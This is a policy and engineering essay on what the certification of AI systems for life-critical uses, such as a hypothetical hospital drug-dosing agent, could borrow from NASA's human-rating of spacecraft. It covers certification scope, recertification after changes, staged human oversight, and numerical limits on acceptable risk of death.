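# What certifying AI systems for safety-critical use could borrow from the human-rating of spacecraft

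## Human-rating and how AI systems are approved today

Human-rating, called man-rating in older documents, is NASA's process for making sure that a space system can safely carry people. It covers rockets and capsules, as well as spacesuits, planetary bases and surface vehicles that keep their occupants alive, and it ends with a certificate that authorizes the system to fly. AI systems now do tasks in which a mistake can kill, such as driving cars on public roads and helping doctors find strokes on brain scans. A use is human-critical if an AI system's failure could kill or permanently disable someone. Regulators approve such uses under several separate bodies of law, most of them older than the technology, and NASA's process may have something to add.

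### What human-rating consists of

*NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA-STD-8719.29; NASA, 2023) describes a human-rated system as one that accommodates human needs, makes effective use of human capabilities, controls hazards with enough certainty to count as safe for human operations, and can recover its crew from an emergency. Its three tenets are that human-rating evaluates the total system to assure that it can safely conduct its required missions, includes design features that let people interact with the system in ways that make it safer and more likely to succeed, and includes features that allow the crew to get out of a hazardous situation alive. The means of control and recovery have to exist in the hardware and software, and evaluating the design cannot substitute for them. A capsule with an excellent test record but no way to escape a failing rocket would therefore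 need a waiver (documented permission not to meet a requirement), however small its calculated risk.

The technical requirements fall into three groups:

- System safety covers a habitable environment, targets for the probability of losing the crew, the ability to suffer at least one failure without disaster, the detection of faults, and some means of containing software that behaves dangerously.
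- Human control covers the crew's ability to monitor and operate the vehicle, and to override its automation when the switch to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe.
- Crew survival and abort covers ways of ending the mission early and bringing the crew home, starting on the launch pad.

Many of these requirements depend on NASA's definition of a catastrophic event, which is an event that kills or permanently disables a crew member or passenger, or an unplanned loss of a major element of the crewed system that could have that result. An event can therefore be catastrophic even if everyone survives. Permanent disability means lasting impairment through the loss or compromised use of a critical part of the body, such as a limb, an eye, the heart or the spine. It includes an injury that prevents a person from returning to gainful work in the occupation they trained for.

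The certificate is a written authorization from the NASA Administrator. It allows a program manager to operate the system within prescribed limits on its reference missions, the defined missions for which NASA has assessed it. A flight vehicle needs the certificate before its first crewed flight, and other systems need it before operational use. Bayt (2024), in *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards*, sets out parallel rules for systems that travel beyond low Earth orbit and fall outside the main directive. The Associate Administrator signs for those systems. Bayt divides certification into four functions: establishing that the requirements are the right ones, verifying that the system meets them, applying experience from earlier programs and accident investigations, and formally accepting the remaining risk. That acceptance, which a test report does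 not include, makes the signing official responsible for a danger that engineers reduced but could not remove. The official first hears from Technical Authorities, safety overseers whose funding does not come from the program.

### From custom to a written standard

NASA flew people for decades before it had formal human-rating requirements. A 2011 NASA historical review begins the written record with a 1988 paper by A. Bond, which offered ten philosophical tenets and 16 criteria. According to NASA's *A perspective on the Human-Rating process of US spacecraft*, a committee from headquarters and four NASA centers began work in November 1992 on a definition for launch vehicles. It described human-rating as a process of satisfying mutual constraints, including cost. The first requirements document, issued in 1998, had 16 entries.

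In 2003 NASA replaced it with an agency-wide directive, NPR 8705.2 (NPR stands for NASA Procedural Requirements), which had about 59 technical requirements. Revision A cut them to about 51 in 2005, and revision B to about 32 in 2008. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew in February 2003, but its historical review attributes the revisions mainly to two programs that tried to apply the directive: the Orbital Space Plane, which was to ride on existing commercial rockets, and Constellation, which was to return astronauts to the Moon. *Safety Requirements for Human Rated Space Systems*, which deals with a European effort to write similar rules, traces the need for them to past space accidents and lessons from the International Space Station.

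The engineers on those programs found some rules too rigid. For example, the 2003 text required that no combination of two failures could kill or disable anyone. By 2008, programs had to protect against only one failure at minimum, and each had to determine by analysis where it needed more protection. Overall, the revisions dictated fewer features and demanded more analysis. NASA still declined to let a calculated reliability figure replace the required features altogether, arguing that nobody could validate the calculations. This old disagreement bears directly on AI, where reliability is at least as hard to calculate.

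NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017) is revision C of the agency's human-rating directive. In December 2023 NASA copied the technical chapter into a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, without changing any requirement, because its rules for writing directives exclude technical requirements. The directive keeps the certification process, so the two documents have to be read together. NASA also accepted numerous comments from its own experts but left them for a later revision, which would take account of its Moon to Mars plans and its changing partnerships with companies.

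That revision does not seem to have arrived. A commercial catalogue of standards lists NASA's 2023 text as the most current. For the directive, one undated NASA list gives revision C an expiry date of July 2024 and another gives July 2025, which suggests that the agency extended it instead of replacing it. Neither list contains a revision D. ISO is also drafting an international standard on safety requirements for human-rated spacecraft, *Space systems* (2026), which was at the committee stage in January 2026.

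### What the certificate does not claim

The directive warns against reading a human-rating as certification for anything other than "carefully managed missions" whose risks someone has evaluated and found acceptable. The rating applies to a particular system on particular missions, so it is not evidence that the same capsule would be safe on a different trajectory or with a different operator.

The directive also has a narrow reach. The International Space Station and the Russian Soyuz spacecraft do not need a human-rating under it, because their programs certify them by other procedures. When companies began to build vehicles to carry astronauts to the station, NASA based its rules for them on NPR 8705.2. According to the text SpaceRef published, the resulting certification applies only to missions that carry NASA crew or people NASA sponsors. Clark (2010) reported in *'Human-rating' document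 hits the Web with new name* that NASA asked people not to call the commercial requirements "human-rating".

NASA does not present compliance with its human-rating requirements as proof of safety. In the 2008 revision, it acknowledged that no set of agency-level requirements could definitively produce safe systems for every human mission, and it describes the 2023 standard as a framework to which the Technical Authorities may add. Project managers are supposed to work out what each requirement is for and then build the safest practical system within limits of mass, cost and schedule.

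### How regulators approve AI in human-critical use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. The maker states an intended use, and the FDA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk. For many devices, that means showing substantial equivalence to a product already on the market; for the riskiest, it means clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. A 2016 law excludes some software that only advises clinicians, provided that they can independently review the basis for its advice. Under these rules, the FDA approved an insulin pump in 2016, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, that adjusts its own background delivery using a glucose sensor. The pump handles one drug and follows one main measurement, so it is far simpler to assess than an AI agent on a hospital ward.

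Aviation regulators start by asking how bad the loss of a function would be. A safety-critical function such as flight control may have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per working hour, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) fits machine learning into this scheme. The applicant lists every condition in which the model will operate, with its expected frequency, and estimates the model's probability of failure across them. Conventional software bounds and monitors the model's output. EASA, the European regulator, considers a failure estimate of this kind necessary but not sufficient. In late 2025, *Defense Acquisition Magazine* listed AI among the technologies without established regulations or standards for certifying aircraft systems.

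The United States has long relied on self-certification for automated vehicles. Manufacturers declare that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and the federal regulator can order a recall if a defect appears later. Some states also require permits. California, for example, requires one for testing and another for deployment. European countries instead approve each vehicle type before sale. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires the safety principles under it to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

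The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a class of high-risk systems. As passed, this class includes AI for listed uses, such as managing critical infrastructure and sorting emergency calls, and AI in many products that already need outside assessment, such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, keep logs and technical documents, test for accuracy and robustness, and design for human oversight, including a way to halt the system in a safe state. They must judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical limit, and for most of the listed uses the provider does the assessment itself. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for AI inside regulated products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

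All four regimes depend on knowing in advance what the system is for. A device has an intended use, an aircraft function has a list of operating conditions, and an automated car has one task. An AI agent, which chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, is hard to define this way when it runs on a general-purpose model. The developer sells the model for almost any task, and a hospital or software company then connects it to something that can hurt people. Regulators can assess the resulting product for a stated use, but they have no established way to test sequences of actions that nobody has listed beforehand. The AI Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models do not amount to certifying a model for any one job. Outside aviation, there is also no agreed figure for how often a system may kill. *Bounding the Black Box* identifies verifiable thresholds of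 this kind as what AI regulation lacks. Its aviation example shows that regulators can set a figure for complex machinery, but that machinery runs deterministic code, which engineers can check against its specification in a way that they cannot check a neural network.

### Earlier proposals

In *Human-rating Automated and Robotic Systems*, Baroff, Dischinger and Fitts (2009) proposed human-rating the automation used in human spaceflight. They noted that NASA had human-rated all the other physical systems it used in human spaceflight, but never the automated and robotic ones. Crews on long missions would depend on machines to run life support and do heavy work, often with a delay of many minutes before anyone on Earth could intervene. They called for a new standard for automated systems that control parts of a vehicle or habitat, remotely controlled robots, and robots that work alongside the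 crew. The standard would regulate how engineers develop these systems as well as how the finished products perform.

Baroff and colleagues were mainly concerned with authority. The standard would need policies on who or what has control at the start, when control passes from person to machine or from one machine to another, and how often a machine must report what it has done. In one of their examples, an astronaut on the Moon has a large six-legged robot as an assistant. She does not want it to touch her fragile suit unless she breaks a leg, in which case she wants it to carry her back to base even if she is unconscious and cannot ask. Neither a rule that the robot must always wait for a command nor one that lets it act whenever it calculates a benefit would meet her needs. Baroff and colleagues do not resolve this difficulty, but they correctly identify it as a problem of deciding the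 conditions under which control changes hands.

Some of what they wanted is now in NASA's rules, whether or not their paper was the cause. NASA lists several automation requirements from its human-system standard, NASA-STD-3001, as necessary for human-rating. They include the ability to override and shut down automation and robots, a safe mode, and recovery after automation fails.

Other writers have looked to aviation for a model. Breaking Defense (2023) drew on the history of military flight testing, while acknowledging that the comparison is imperfect because neural networks are opaque and flight-control logic is more deterministic. Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, an opinion piece, suggests certifying AI through schooling and a check ride, as examiners certify pilots without inspecting their neurons. This would avoid having to explain the network's inner workings.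 But it depends on knowing how performance on a short test relates to performance in the years that follow, which examiners know for people but not for AI. A weak pilot who passes also flies only one aircraft at a time, whereas a flaw in an AI system is present in every copy.

Baroff and colleagues confined themselves to spaceflight. The extension of human-rating to AI systems on the ground is this reference's own comparison.

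### A hospital dosing agent

This comparison uses a hypothetical case in which a group of hospitals uses an AI agent to set and change drug doses on its wards, over an assumed 100,000 patient stays a year. The agent reads each patient's record, laboratory results and bedside monitors. Once a physician has prescribed a drug, the agent chooses the starting dose and later raises, lowers or pauses it. It sends new rates directly to infusion pumps and instructs nurses to give tablets and injections. It may order the blood tests it needs to set a dose, but it may not start a drug that no physician has prescribed.

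It can harm patients through doses that are too high or too low. Too much insulin can deprive the brain of sugar, and too much of an opioid can stop a patient's breathing. An overdose of heparin, which prevents clots, can cause bleeding in the brain, while too little can let a clot form and block an artery in the lung. Some antibiotics can permanently destroy hearing if their level in the blood stays too high. In NASA's vocabulary, the patient resembles a passenger, a person aboard who has no task in running the system. Nurses, pharmacists and physicians are closer to operators, NASA's term for anyone who interacts with the system during the mission, including controllers on the ground.

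A catastrophic event for this agent is, first, a death or permanent disability that results from a dose it set or failed to set. NASA defines disability partly by whether a person can return to their occupation, but many patients have retired, so the definition here has to rely on the loss of a critical bodily function. NASA also counts the loss of a major part of the system as catastrophic, which transfers well to a hospital. If the agent loses its data feed and the pumps on a ward keep running at old rates that could kill someone, the hospital has lost a major part of the system. That counts as a catastrophic event even if a nurse steps in and nobody is harmed.

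The cause of a death is harder to establish in a hospital than in space. Astronauts are healthy when they board, so a death in flight suggests that the mission caused it, whereas hospital patients often die of the illness that brought them in. If 2 percent of patients died this way, 100,000 stays a year would include about 2,000 deaths, and chance alone would give that total a standard deviation of about 44. An agent that killed ten patients a year would not be detectable from the totals. The hospital would have to review cases one by one, with a rule for which ones to count. A workable rule is to count a death or disability against the agent if a different dose, chosen on the information available at the time, would probably have prevented it.

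## What a certificate covers and when it lapses

A human-rating certificate stops covering a flight if NASA changes the system, operates it outside the prescribed limits or sends it on a different kind of mission. All three conditions are harder to define for an AI agent.

### Where the system ends

NASA certifies the "crewed space system". This means the parts that people occupy and that keep them alive, plus everything physically attached to those parts during the mission. NASA gives four examples of where the boundary runs:

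- A rocket that launches a crewed capsule is inside. The certificate covers the rocket and capsule operating together during ascent.
- A propulsion module that reaches space without people and later docks with a crewed spacecraft is also inside. Some requirements already apply while it approaches.
- The rocket that launched that module, separately from the crew, is outside.
- A launch pad is physically connected to the vehicle when the crew boards, but only the pad systems that interact with the vehicle are inside.

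NASA's definition of critical software includes ground-control programs whose behavior could lead to a catastrophic event or an abort. A dangerous function therefore remains subject to the software requirements even if a program manager moves it from the spacecraft to a computer on Earth.

Most of this applies to the hospital dosing agent. The model, the software that relays its orders, and the infusion pumps are like the rocket and capsule, because their safety depends on how they work together. A tool the hospital connects later, such as a program that predicts drug levels from kidney function, is like the propulsion module. The systems that send the agent laboratory results or page a nurse are inside the boundary, and the payroll system is outside.

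NASA can leave the module's rocket out of the certification because engineers can check the module after it arrives. An AI model's training is also over before the hospital uses the model, but training determines how the model behaves, and nobody can yet inspect a finished model well enough to make its training irrelevant. A certifier would therefore need records of the training as well as the finished model.

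### When NASA has to certify again

Bayt treats human-rating as a certification of the design. Each reference mission stands for a class of missions, with limits wide enough to include the flights NASA plans in that class. A separate certification of flight readiness then confirms that the hardware and flight plan for each actual mission stay within those limits. NASA therefore does not have to human-rate the same lander from scratch for every landing.

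Before each flight, the program manager reviews whether the program has kept the system in its certified configuration, whether the mission stays within the certified limits, what went wrong on the previous flight, and which changes to design, manufacturing or testing could affect the crew's risk. Bayt's rules tie renewal to events instead of a calendar. NASA must certify the system again after a substantial change to it or its operation, or after building, testing or flying it reveals a gap in the earlier certification that raises the risk. The program manager, any Technical Authority or the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center can require an update. This "delta" certification covers only the affected items.

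A spacecraft can lose the basis for its certificate even if nobody has altered it. An anomaly may show that the original analysis was wrong, or that the vehicle operated outside the conditions it was tested for, as when thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule ran outside their qualification limits.

An agent on hospital wards has no break, like the one between flights, in which to hold such a review. At 100,000 stays a year, it would receive about 274 new patients a day. The hospital would have to hold reviews at fixed intervals, before any change took effect, and after any serious event.

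### Test like you fly

NASA engineers have a principle called "test like you fly", which means testing a system in a configuration and conditions as close as possible to those of the real flight. Under Bayt's rules, flight tests are meant to show whether the hardware, software and, on crewed tests, the people work together in the real environment. They are also meant to check the analytical models that engineers rely on for conditions that no normal flight should reach. Bayt prefers an uncrewed flight test before a crewed one but accepts that this may not be feasible for every phase of flight.

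SpaceX and Blue Origin must each fly an uncrewed demonstration of the lunar lander they are building for NASA's Artemis program before carrying crew. In March 2026, NASA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, criticized the omissions allowed in these demonstrations. They do not have to include life support, airlocks or, on SpaceX's Starship, the elevator, according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026).

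The elevator matters because Starship's cabin is at the top of a lander 171 feet tall. Astronauts must descend 115 feet to the surface, and if the elevator fails they currently have no other way back in. A demonstration without the elevator cannot show whether it works when the lander is tilted. Leaving out life support also misses a chance to see how lunar dust affects the equipment. The Apollo crews found that dust can stick to seals and clog filters.

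Because they omit equipment, the demonstration landers will weigh less than the crewed ones, so they will need less propellant and fewer launches to supply it. The demonstrations will therefore not fully test the refueling operation that the crewed missions depend on. NASA also does not require either company to demonstrate the full sequence of ascent, return and docking.

NASA officials told the Inspector General that excluding life support was "a careful choice based on risk, cost, and schedule". They also maintain that the program follows the test-like-you-fly guidance, according to Gizmodo. NASA has strengthened one part of SpaceX's test. The original contract required only a "skeleton" lander that did not have to take off again. NASA later added a liftoff and engine firing, but not the return to orbit that Blue Origin's test includes.

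The choice has some logic, since engineers can test much of a life-support system on the ground. But neither ground tests nor the Earth-orbit test flight that NASA has since added for 2027 can fully reproduce dust, low gravity and a sloping surface together. *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, a report by NASA's Office of Inspector General, says in its summary that gaps remain in NASA's testing and its analyses of crew survival, but none of its five recommendations calls for adding the missing equipment to the demonstrations.

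For the dosing agent, the equivalent shortcut would be to test the model only on stored patient records. That would leave out late laboratory results, pumps that lose their connection and nurses who are busy with another patient. A more realistic test would take the exact agent the hospital intends to use and run it on a live ward, with its orders going to a screen while staff continue to set the doses. Engineers could also send the same orders to pumps that empty into a bag. Neither test would show how staff behave once they come to rely on the agent, so the first patients it doses would still need extra protection.

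### An agent with no single reference mission

An agent that runs on a general-purpose model has no single reference mission, and its behavior on any one task depends on at least four things that can change separately:

- The model version. A developer may replace the model while the product keeps its name.
- The instructions, meaning the standing text that tells the agent what to do and what to avoid.
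- The tools, which determine what the agent can see and do.
- The users, whose messages and notes become part of what the model responds to.

Engineers cannot use the size of a change to the agent to judge its effect. A new sentence about insulin in the agent's instructions might also change how it doses heparin, and only testing would show this, whereas a new seat in a capsule changes a known weight in a known place. A certificate for the model alone would therefore be little evidence of safety on a ward. The certificate has to cover one configuration for one use, and the hospital has to help define that use because the developer does not know its wards.

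Regulators of automated vehicles already use a similar concept, the operational design domain. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as the area, time of day, weather and type of road. A company might limit its robotaxis to certain streets of one city and exclude heavy snow. Manufacturers applying to deploy such vehicles in California must state the domain and certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside it. The second requirement is especially worth copying because it means the limit must be built into the machine.

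In aviation, too, claims about an AI system's safety hold only within the domain that its developer has declared and validated, according to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026). Operators also need to watch for drift, a change in the incoming data or the system's outputs that makes the original tests less relevant. The study found that practical guidance for this stage is still vague or left to developers and operators.

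An operational design domain would solve only part of the hospital's problem. A car can usually detect where it is and whether it is snowing, but the dosing agent may not be able to detect that someone recorded the wrong weight or that a patient is also taking pills brought from home. The domain also describes only the system's surroundings, so a certificate for an agent would have to specify its model, instructions and tools too.

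US aviation regulators distinguish "learned" AI, whose training ends before deployment, from "learning" AI, which adapts in service and needs additional oversight. An agent that runs on a fixed model should still be certified as "learning" AI if it saves notes about one patient that affect how it treats the next.

### How regulators treat changes

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the specific modifications it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long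 as it follows the plan. The FDA expects such changes to stay within the device's intended use.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change made after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alter its intended purpose. If a hospital makes such a change itself, it takes on the legal duties of a provider.

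The table applies these general rules to three changes in the dosing agent. The entries are inferences, not rulings by either regulator.

| Change | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model with a new version | Hard to include, because the maker cannot describe in advance how the new model will differ. The change probably needs a new submission. | Substantial if the provider did not plan for it and it affects a required property, such as accuracy. |
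| The agent gains a new tool | The plan could cover a connection to another brand of the same type of monitor. It could not cover a tool for starting new drugs, which would change the intended use. | A tool for starting new drugs changes the intended purpose. An unplanned monitor connection counts only if it affects compliance. |
| The hospital changes an instruction, such as the target range for blood sugar | The plan could let hospitals choose among ranges that the maker has tested. It could not cover free editing. | A choice among settings in the original assessment is not substantial. An unplanned rewrite is, if it affects compliance. |

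Both systems work best for a narrow model whose maker retrains it on more data and repeats the same tests, and less well for a general-purpose model. A fixed set of tests for approving new versions would cover only the failures its authors had thought of, and a new version may fail in new ways.

Freezing the model has drawbacks too. The hospital would have to use a model with known flaws for longer, and the developer might withdraw the old version. A certificate for a fixed version is of little use unless the developer has agreed to keep that version available.

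Under both laws, the maker usually judges first whether a change is important enough to need review. NASA's rules are stricter here, because a Technical Authority can require recertification even if the program manager considers the change harmless. A similar rule would be useful for AI agents, because their makers have a commercial interest in frequent updates and often cannot predict what those updates will do.

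### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that gives a medical AI a narrow authorization. An app from Nolla Health, a New York company, photographs a patient's face, asks about medical history and can issue a first prescription for acne without a doctor's visit. The pilot covers mild to moderate acne. Severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*), as do cases that need anything other than a topical drug (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

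The legal basis is the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which gives Nolla temporary relief from certain state rules. It lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it. Nolla may not use the relief for any service outside its written proposal, and every party must sign any amendment to that proposal. Nolla also may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. The agreement expressly does not endorse the technology, whereas the NASA official who signs a human-rating certificate formally accepts the remaining risk. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), which concerned an earlier pilot, the department called each such agreement a "controlled test" of one way of delivering a service.

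The pilot also uses staged exposure, in which human checks loosen as evidence accumulates. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
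3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a human.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Requiring the state's approval prevents the company from loosening the checks on its own.

These targets are more suitable for acne cream than for hospital drugs. At 95 percent agreement, physicians could object to one prescription in 20, and from the second stage the patient may already be using the drug by the time a physician objects. Even if 500 patients had no serious events, the true rate could still be about one in 170. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which adds some evidence, but not from patients using the live service.

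The state's oversight depends partly on what the company tells it. Nolla reports monthly figures such as the number of patients and the outcomes it has observed. Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, has a similar weakness. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the first results came from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians had reviewed, although the state has begun an independent review.

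That pilot has larger stages, with physicians checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The pilot was still in its first stage when the five-month results came out. Sunil reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts argue that prescribing systems should meet standards comparable to those for human doctors.

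Companies will also want to widen a narrow scope. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to treat patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring birth control prescriptions. Either change would require a signed amendment to the current agreement.

### A scope statement for the dosing agent

The dosing agent would need a tighter version of the same arrangement. At 274 new patients a day, it would get through Utah's first 100 patients in under nine hours, so its stages would need a minimum length and a small number of wards as well as a patient count. A certificate might read as follows, with figures and exclusions that clinicians would have to settle:

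> The agent may set, raise, lower or pause doses of insulin, heparin, morphine and gentamicin for adults on the listed medical and surgical wards, after a physician has prescribed the drug. It may order the blood tests this requires. It may not treat patients who are pregnant, on dialysis or in intensive care, or whose weight and kidney function have not been measured in the past 24 hours. Software separate from the agent must block any dose above the limit set by the hospital's pharmacists. A nurse must be able to reach each patient within five minutes. The certified configuration is one fixed model version, the full text of its instructions, and the listed tools, pumps and data connections. The agent may not carry information from one patient to another. It must start on two wards only, where a pharmacist must approve every dose in advance for at least three months and 1,000 patients. For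 the next six months, a pharmacist must review every dose within a day. Each later stage requires written approval from the certifying official. The certificate expires after 18 months.

Some changes should void this certificate at once, including a new model version (even one the developer calls a minor update), a tool that allows a new kind of action, and the removal of the separate dose limits. The hospital's software should check the model version continuously and return dosing to the staff if it has changed. The certificate would not cover use on children or in intensive care, however well the agent had performed elsewhere.

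A new brand of pump, a fifth drug or an edited instruction could go through a delta certification, and the hospital could keep using the certified configuration in the meantime. For an edited instruction, though, the hospital should repeat the tests for every drug, because an edit that mentions one drug could also affect how the system handles the others.

The certificate could also lapse without any change to the agent. Suppose the laboratory starts to report blood sugar in millimoles per liter instead of milligrams per deciliter. The numbers would fall by a factor of 18, and an agent that missed the change would read a dangerously high level as a dangerously low one. The data connection would no longer match the certified configuration, so the agent would have to stop dosing insulin until someone had tested it again. A case review could also cause a lapse. If it showed that the agent misjudged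 gentamicin doses in patients with failing kidneys, the hospital would have to exclude those patients immediately, and the certifying official would have to decide whether the evidence for the other patients was still valid.

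## How much risk to life is acceptable

A certificate defines what a system may do, but the official who signs it must also decide what risk of killing someone is acceptable. NASA expresses this limit as a loss-of-crew probability, the estimated chance that a mission kills or permanently disables a crew member. Its limits for whole missions range from 1 in 270 for a stay at the International Space Station to 1 in 30 for the first Artemis landings on the Moon. If a hospital applied even the stricter limit to its dosing agent, it would be allowing the agent to kill or permanently disable hundreds of patients a year.

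### Who sets the limits

NASA sets two levels of safety. The safety threshold is the least safety it will tolerate on a given reference mission, and the safety goal is a higher level it aims to reach over repeated missions. Having both allows NASA to fly a new vehicle before it is as safe as it should eventually become. The Associate Administrator for the relevant part of NASA defines and justifies both levels, and the Administrator approves them.

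Engineers work to a third figure, the program requirement, which NASA derives from the goal and the threshold. The requirement has to state how certain the engineers must be that the vehicle meets it, because the calculated risk is uncertain. A program can also write a stricter figure than the threshold into a company's contract, so that a vehicle that misses the contract figure may still meet the threshold. NASA treats the calculated risk as only one part of the case for safety, alongside a list of the main dangers and evidence that the crew could survive them.

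### Flights to the space station

In 2011 Ed Mango, who then ran the NASA program that pays companies to carry astronauts to the space station, gave three limits on the risk to a crew in an interview that Boing Boing excerpted. They were 1 in 500 for ascent, 1 in 500 for entry, and 1 in 270 for a whole mission of up to 210 days. He said NASA kept ascent and entry separate so that a company could not make up for a riskier return with a very safe launch. A vehicle that only just met both of those limits would have a combined risk of about 1 in 250, so it would fail the mission limit even if nothing could go wrong in orbit.

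NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) sets different limits, 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined and 1 in 200 for the 210-day mission. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 for ascent alone, which fits the combined figure better than it fits Mango's. Under the 2017 limits, a vehicle that used its full allowance for ascent and entry would have about 1 in 333 left for its time in orbit, or 60 percent of the total. The main danger during the months at the station is that a micrometeorite or debris damages the heat shield and nobody notices before the return.

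The limit of 1 in 200 applies to the vehicle alone. Inspections from the station could find some of this damage, but NASA excluded their benefit to measure how robust the company's own design was. NASA also set a looser limit of 1 in 55 for losing the mission, for example because the capsule cannot dock or has to return early.

By 2018, different parts of NASA planned to judge the same two vehicles, Boeing's Starliner and SpaceX's Crew Dragon, against different limits. The table gives the four approaches described in *NASA Commercial Crew Program*, a July 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

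| Who would judge | Limit | Inspections from the station counted? | Debris model used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | Yes | New |
| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | No | New |
| Program office | 1 in 270 | No | Old |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | No | New for SpaceX, old for Boeing |

NASA's safety office set the agency's safety threshold at 1 in 150 in 2011. A 2014 update to NASA's orbital debris model made every limit harder to meet. A capsule could therefore pass one assessment and fail another without any change to its design.

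NASA's independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel expected neither Boeing nor SpaceX to achieve a 1 in 500 risk of losing the crew during ascent and entry, SpaceNews reported in January 2018. But according to GAO, NASA later recorded that Boeing met its contract's loss-of-crew requirement in August 2019 and SpaceX met its own in March 2020. If the contracts still used the same debris models as in 2018, Boeing's requirement was easier to meet than SpaceX's.

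### Why NASA accepts more risk on the Moon

For the first two Artemis landings, the threshold for the risk of losing the crew is 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. These figures come from the Inspector General's March 2026 report, as summarized in Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. The difference, about 1 in 120, covers the rest of the mission, including the launch from Earth and the return. If both missions only just met the whole-mission threshold, the chance of losing at least one crew would be about 1 in 15.

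The Inspector General compares these thresholds with a risk of 1 in 10 for Apollo and 1 in 70 for the space shuttle, but the numbers are of different kinds, so an Artemis crew will not necessarily be three times as safe as an Apollo crew. The Artemis figures are upper limits on calculated risk. The shuttle figure matches its record of two crews lost in 135 flights. The Apollo figure must be an estimate, because all nine crews that flew to the Moon came home. Even with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster on each flight, that would happen about 39 percent of the time, so Apollo's record neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

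The limits differ partly because engineers can make some missions safer than others. A capsule at the space station must be able to bring its crew back to Earth within 24 hours of a decision to leave. A crew on the Moon first has to take off and dock with another spacecraft, and NASA could not rescue astronauts stranded there, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. NASA begins to estimate what is achievable when a mission is still little more than a general idea, according to *Probability of Loss of Crew Achievability Studies for NASA's Exploration Systems Development*.

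The acceptable risk per flight also depends on the number of flights. NASA planned two landings for 2028, whereas its commercial crew vehicles must be able to make two trips a year to the station. If each flight had a 1 in 30 chance of killing the crew, two flights a year would kill a crew about every 15 years.

But what engineers can achieve does not determine what is acceptable. If the safest possible lander had a 1 in 5 chance of killing its crew, NASA should cancel the landing instead of setting the threshold at 1 in 5. The limit of 1 in 30 partly reflects a judgment that, for the country and the astronauts who volunteer, reaching the Moon is worth that risk of death. A hospital could not judge that having software set its drug doses is worth the same risk.

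### The argument for a numerical limit

Spaceflight always carries risk, so an official who approves a flight accepts some chance of deaths even without stating a number. But this does not mean a number should govern the decision. The official could instead demand the safest practical vehicle, and a fixed limit may tempt engineers to stop improving a design once it passes. NASA partly addresses this problem by setting a safety goal stricter than the threshold and by requiring protection against failures regardless of the calculated risk. The official could also avoid the risk by canceling the flight, so meeting a limit does not show that the mission is worth flying. Hospitals cannot avoid risk this way, because patients need drugs and human staff also get doses wrong.

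A written limit on risk should make officials more accountable, because other people can check whether they kept to it, but the method of calculating the risk needs to be fixed along with the limit, before anyone knows the result. NASA had four combinations of limit and method, so officials could have passed or failed the same capsule by choosing among them, and GAO warned that NASA might not clearly document how much risk it was accepting. NASA has also declined to give any figure for Artemis II, its crewed flight around the Moon. Still, GAO could find the inconsistency only because NASA had written its limits down. If the rules had required only an "acceptable" risk, auditors would have had nothing to compare.

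A common measure also helps engineers choose between designs. Both commercial crew companies added debris shielding to improve their loss-of-crew figures. But a calculation covers only the accidents that analysts have thought of. Dezfuli, who worked at NASA, and Everett call a calculated value "scant evidence" that the real probability is the same. Omissions matter less when engineers compare two versions of one vehicle than when they compare two different vehicles, because the same omissions affect the figures for both versions.

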